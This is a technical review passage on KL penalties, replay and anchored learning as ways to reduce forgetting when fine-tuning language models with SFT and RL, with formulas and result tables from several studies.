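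Kumar and colleagues use a transfer coefficient to explain why a penalty on random tokens can protect old abilities. The coefficient is the largest ratio of a weight change's effect on an old ability to its effect on the penalised text, over the directions in which training moves the model. In the two-weight example, a change in b affects the old prompts but not the new ones, so the coefficient for a penalty on new prompts is infinite. If the drift on random text were a² + b², the coefficient would be 2, and keeping that drift below 0.1 would keep the drift on the old prompts below 0.2.

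The model's predictions on the penalty text therefore have to depend on the same weights as the old abilities, but the text doesn't have to resemble those abilities. A curated set of real examples worked better than random tokens when both sets were small, but random tokens did as well or better with larger sets. The theory also predicts that random text isn't enough when the new task directly conflicts with a closely related ability, in which case the penalty needs relevant examples. The theory relies on an approximation for small changes, so it offers no firm guarantee over a long training run.

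A penalty on separate text need not slow training much. The random-token method added about 11% to the time per training step, compared with 37% for the ordinary KL penalty, because the starting model processes the fixed text only once, before training begins.

### Changing β in RL

Chen and colleagues tested the KL penalty directly by comparing GRPO at β = 0.05 with GRPO at β = 0. The tradeoff between learning and forgetting was similar in every setting except Llama models trained on IFEval. This is not surprising, since a β of 0.05 barely changes the best achievable accuracy, and the result therefore provides little evidence about what a stronger penalty could do.

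The exception may have to do with how many ways there are to obey an instruction. A useless answer that stays under a word limit gets the same reward as a good one. The KL penalty separates the two because it favours right answers that the starting model would have given. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Shen and colleagues tried β at 0.001 and 0.01 in their November 2026 study of solutions that models lose during RL. They tested maths and coding problems from the same domain as the training set. The penalty was most likely to work in this setting because it applied to the same kind of prompt they used to measure forgetting.

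In maths, both KL penalty settings reduced how much the models learned, but they still lost more of their earlier solutions than with replay. Neither setting matched replay in one-try accuracy or in success within 64 tries. In coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the success within 64 tries but sharply reduced learning.

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the starting models could already solve. Within 64 tries, those models solved 81% to 86% of the coding problems but only 60% to 77% of the maths problems. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it can protect solutions the model already had but works against those it discovers during training. Replay can protect both. The explanation is plausible, but maths and coding differ in many other ways. A better test would vary the starting success rate within one domain.

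Some developers periodically replace the frozen reference with a newer copy of the model. The penalty then protects recent gains, but it no longer directly limits drift from the original model, so the model can gradually lose capabilities from one copy to the next.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably protect against a high learning rate either. Shen and colleagues varied the learning rate in maths training from 6e-7 to 6e-6. Ordinary RL collapsed at 3e-6 and 6e-6, and adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this. Replay remained stable at both rates. Models trained with replay at 6e-6 learned more and lost less of their existing capabilities than models trained with the penalty at 3e-6.

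The clearest case for a weak penalty comes from a much smaller model. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reduced planning to finding a route through a network of 100 points joined by one-way links. They trained a one-layer transformer on example routes with SFT. They then ran RL on some of the same pairs of start and end points and some new pairs, leaving out the remaining old pairs to measure forgetting.

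Without a penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but kept forgetting the old ones that RL didn't cover. A strong penalty limited how well it learned the new pairs. A weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance, and the model learned the new pairs much better than it did under stronger penalties.

The formula for the optimum implies that a weight that small leaves essentially no room for wrong answers, so the benefit must come from somewhere else. The model's routes suggest that the penalty helps by keeping its choices from narrowing. Without a penalty, the model kept narrowing its choices even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. It eventually gave the same route in all 100 samples for a pair, although other routes were also correct, and its accuracy on unseen pairs fell.

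Wang and colleagues prove that this narrowing is the expected result of their form of RL. Each time the model samples a correct route, that route becomes a little more likely. A route sampled often by chance is then more likely to be sampled again, and no reward favours the neglected alternatives. Even a tiny KL penalty pulls the model back towards them.

GRPO should narrow more slowly in this situation because it makes no update when all the sampled answers are right. The experiment used a basic algorithm without that safeguard, so its results may overstate how much a penalty would help a developer using GRPO. The value 0.0001 is also specific to this small model.

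### A KL term in SFT

SFT normally has no KL penalty, but developers can add one to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

β now weighs the penalty against a prediction loss instead of a reward, so its values don't carry over from RL.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the December 2025 study, tested this loss with LoRA on Qwen2.5 chat models of four sizes, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each run trained on 1,000 examples from one of five writing tasks, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The researchers repeated every run with seven random seeds.

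They also tried what they call approximate replay, which adds ordinary next-token training on an open collection of web text. The next table shows the average change in points across the four sizes. Target gain is the rise in a score for similarity to the reference answers, which started at about 81, and forgetting is the fall in the average of six general benchmarks:

| β | Without replay: target gain / forgetting | One replay example per training example: target gain / forgetting |
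|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 / 15.4 | 2.4 / 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 / 8.4 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 1.5 / −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.4 / −0.2 |

A β of 0.001 nearly halved the forgetting without reducing the gain. Raising it to 0.01 removed over 90% of the forgetting but also more than a quarter of the gain. Combining the smaller β with replay cut forgetting by about four fifths and kept the whole gain.

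The first column shows that indirect protection can be strong. The penalty applied only to the writing tasks, but it also preserved scores on general knowledge, coding and common sense. In these runs, unlike in the two-weight example, changes to the target outputs evidently came with damage elsewhere. The penalty also removed most of the larger models' disadvantage. Without it, the smallest model lost 19% of its original general score and the largest lost 31%. At β = 0.01, no model lost more than 4%.

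The unpenalised runs are a weak baseline, however, because the researchers chose one learning rate from early runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used it throughout. Lin and Joshi both found that a lower rate can prevent much of the forgetting in SFT, and a penalty that resists every change may partly have the same effect. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate both with and without the penalty. The target score is also coarse, since an answer can resemble the reference more closely without being better.

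The replay result appears to conflict with the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues, in which next-token training on another model's data made forgetting worse. The results most likely differ because ordinary fine-tuning caused different amounts of forgetting in the two experiments. Training on somewhat different web text does some harm of its own, but this matters less when ordinary fine-tuning would lower scores by 15 points.

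For full fine-tuning, the study estimates that the KL penalty increases computation by about half, because a frozen copy of the original model also has to process every example. Storing that copy takes extra memory. LoRA avoids the extra memory because it leaves the original weights frozen, so switching off the small added matrices gives back the original model.

A penalty towards the starting model pulls against the training examples for the whole run. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, tried to remove this conflict with a method they call anchored learning:

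1. They fine-tune a copy of the model with ordinary SFT and freeze it.
2. They go back to the starting model and calculate predictions halfway between its own and those of the frozen SFT model.
3. They train the model to match these intermediate predictions for five epochs.
4. They calculate a new halfway point from the updated model and repeat, for five rounds in all.

Each round has a nearby target, so the model approaches the SFT model in limited steps. If it matched every target exactly, the starting model's share in the blend would halve each round and end at 1/32, or about 3%. Anchored learning therefore doesn't keep the model near the starting model on the target task. If it reduces forgetting, the reason must be either the path the weights take during training or the model's inexact match to its targets.

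The method did reduce forgetting on iGSM, a set of synthetic school maths problems, but it didn't remove it. The table compares it with SFT at a low learning rate of 1 millionth:

| Qwen2.5 size | Maths accuracy: low-rate SFT / anchored | General score: start / low-rate SFT / anchored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95.4% / 95.0% | 45.2% / 37.4% / 39.5% |
| 3 billion | 93.0% / 93.6% | 57.1% / 49.6% / 53.3% |
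| 7 billion | 97.0% / 96.8% | 67.4% / 59.2% / 61.6% |

Anchored learning still lost 3.8 to 5.8 points, compared with 7.5 to 8.2 for SFT at a low learning rate. Ordinary SFT at a learning rate of 1e-5 had cut the 3-billion-parameter model's general score by more than half, so lowering the learning rate alone achieved most of the improvement over that run. Anchored learning takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as SFT.

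Wang and colleagues also used SFT with a fixed KL penalty as a baseline. They report that their baselines generally reduced forgetting by giving up much of the gain on the target task. But they set the penalty weight to 0.2, whereas the useful values in the December 2025 study were 0.001 and 0.01. The programs may scale the penalty differently, but a single value that high is a poor test of the method.

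In the CapTrack experiments, Thede and colleagues likewise found that regularisation that reduced forgetting also reduced gains in the target domain. The December 2025 results show that this trade-off isn't inevitable, since the smallest β reduced forgetting without reducing the gain, but the next larger value already reduced it.

### Protecting only the right answers

A more selective penalty might avoid the exchange. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from August 2026, starts by splitting the KL divergence into three parts. Let q be the starting model's chance of a right answer and p the new model's. Averaged over the starting model's answers, the divergence is

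$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + q\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0^+\,\|\,\pi^+) + (1-q)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0^-\,\|\,\pi^-)$$

The first part compares only the two success rates. The second compares how the models choose among right answers, and the third how they choose among wrong ones. If a model improves from 20% to 90% and changes nothing else, the first part still adds 1.36 nats, which penalizes the model for learning the task. The third part penalizes it for changing which mistakes it tends to make.

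The proposed penalty, CoKL, measures only how the model's mix of right answers differs from the original model's. If accuracy improves from 20% to 90% and the mix stays the same, the penalty is zero. If accuracy improves by the same amount but "x = 12" falls from 80% of right answers to 20% and "The answer is 12" rises to 80%, the penalty is 0.83 nats. In the ideal case, the optimum is 100% accuracy with the original mix, however large β is.

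An ordinary penalty always leaves the optimum short of 100%, but how far short depends on its direction. With the starting model's answers as the reference, the best accuracy is

$$p = \frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, this gives 65% at β = 0.5, the same as the usual reverse KL. At β = 0.05, it gives only 96%, while reverse KL allows almost perfect accuracy. CoKL's theoretical advantage over a weak reverse-KL penalty is therefore tiny. The advantage is larger compared with strong penalties and with penalties that average over the starting model's answers.

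The method first has the starting model answer a set of prompts. A program checks the answers and stores the correct ones. During RL on the new task, one part of the penalty raises the probability of these stored answers, and a second part lowers the probability of the correct answers that the current model gives to the same prompts. If the current model's mix of correct answers is the same as the starting model's, the two parts cancel on average.

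The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on maths and then used RL to improve their general conversation. Their table rescales the scores. In maths, 100 is the score before the conversation training and 0 is the score after RL without a penalty. In conversation, 0 is the score before that training and 100 is the score after RL without a penalty:

| Penalty | 0.6 billion: maths / conversation | 1.7 billion: maths / conversation | 4 billion: maths / conversation |
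|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, right answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

CoKL had the highest average of the two scores at every model size, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the next best method. Most of its advantage over forward KL on all answers came from conversation in the smallest model. Its maths retention was only 0.5 to 2.2 points higher.

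The direction of the penalty made a much larger difference. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it rises sharply when the new model stops giving them, while reverse KL can barely change. This may explain why reverse KL protected maths poorly in the 1.7-billion-weight model. It doesn't explain the score of −340, which means the largest model lost over four times as much maths ability with the penalty as without it. Rescaling can produce extreme figures when the unpenalised loss is small, so this score makes the drop in ordinary points look worse than it was.

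The theorem about accuracy assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. In the experiment, the reward came from conversation and the penalty was meant to preserve maths, so the theorem can't explain the better conversation scores. It leaves out how the two tasks compete through the weights they share.

That competition brought back the trade-off between learning conversation and keeping maths ability. When the researchers varied β on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a value of 10 held back learning in conversation and a value of 0.1 let the model lose more of its maths ability, so they chose 1. The method also needs a reliable way to mark answers on the old task, which is easy for maths and for programs with tests but hard for open-ended writing.
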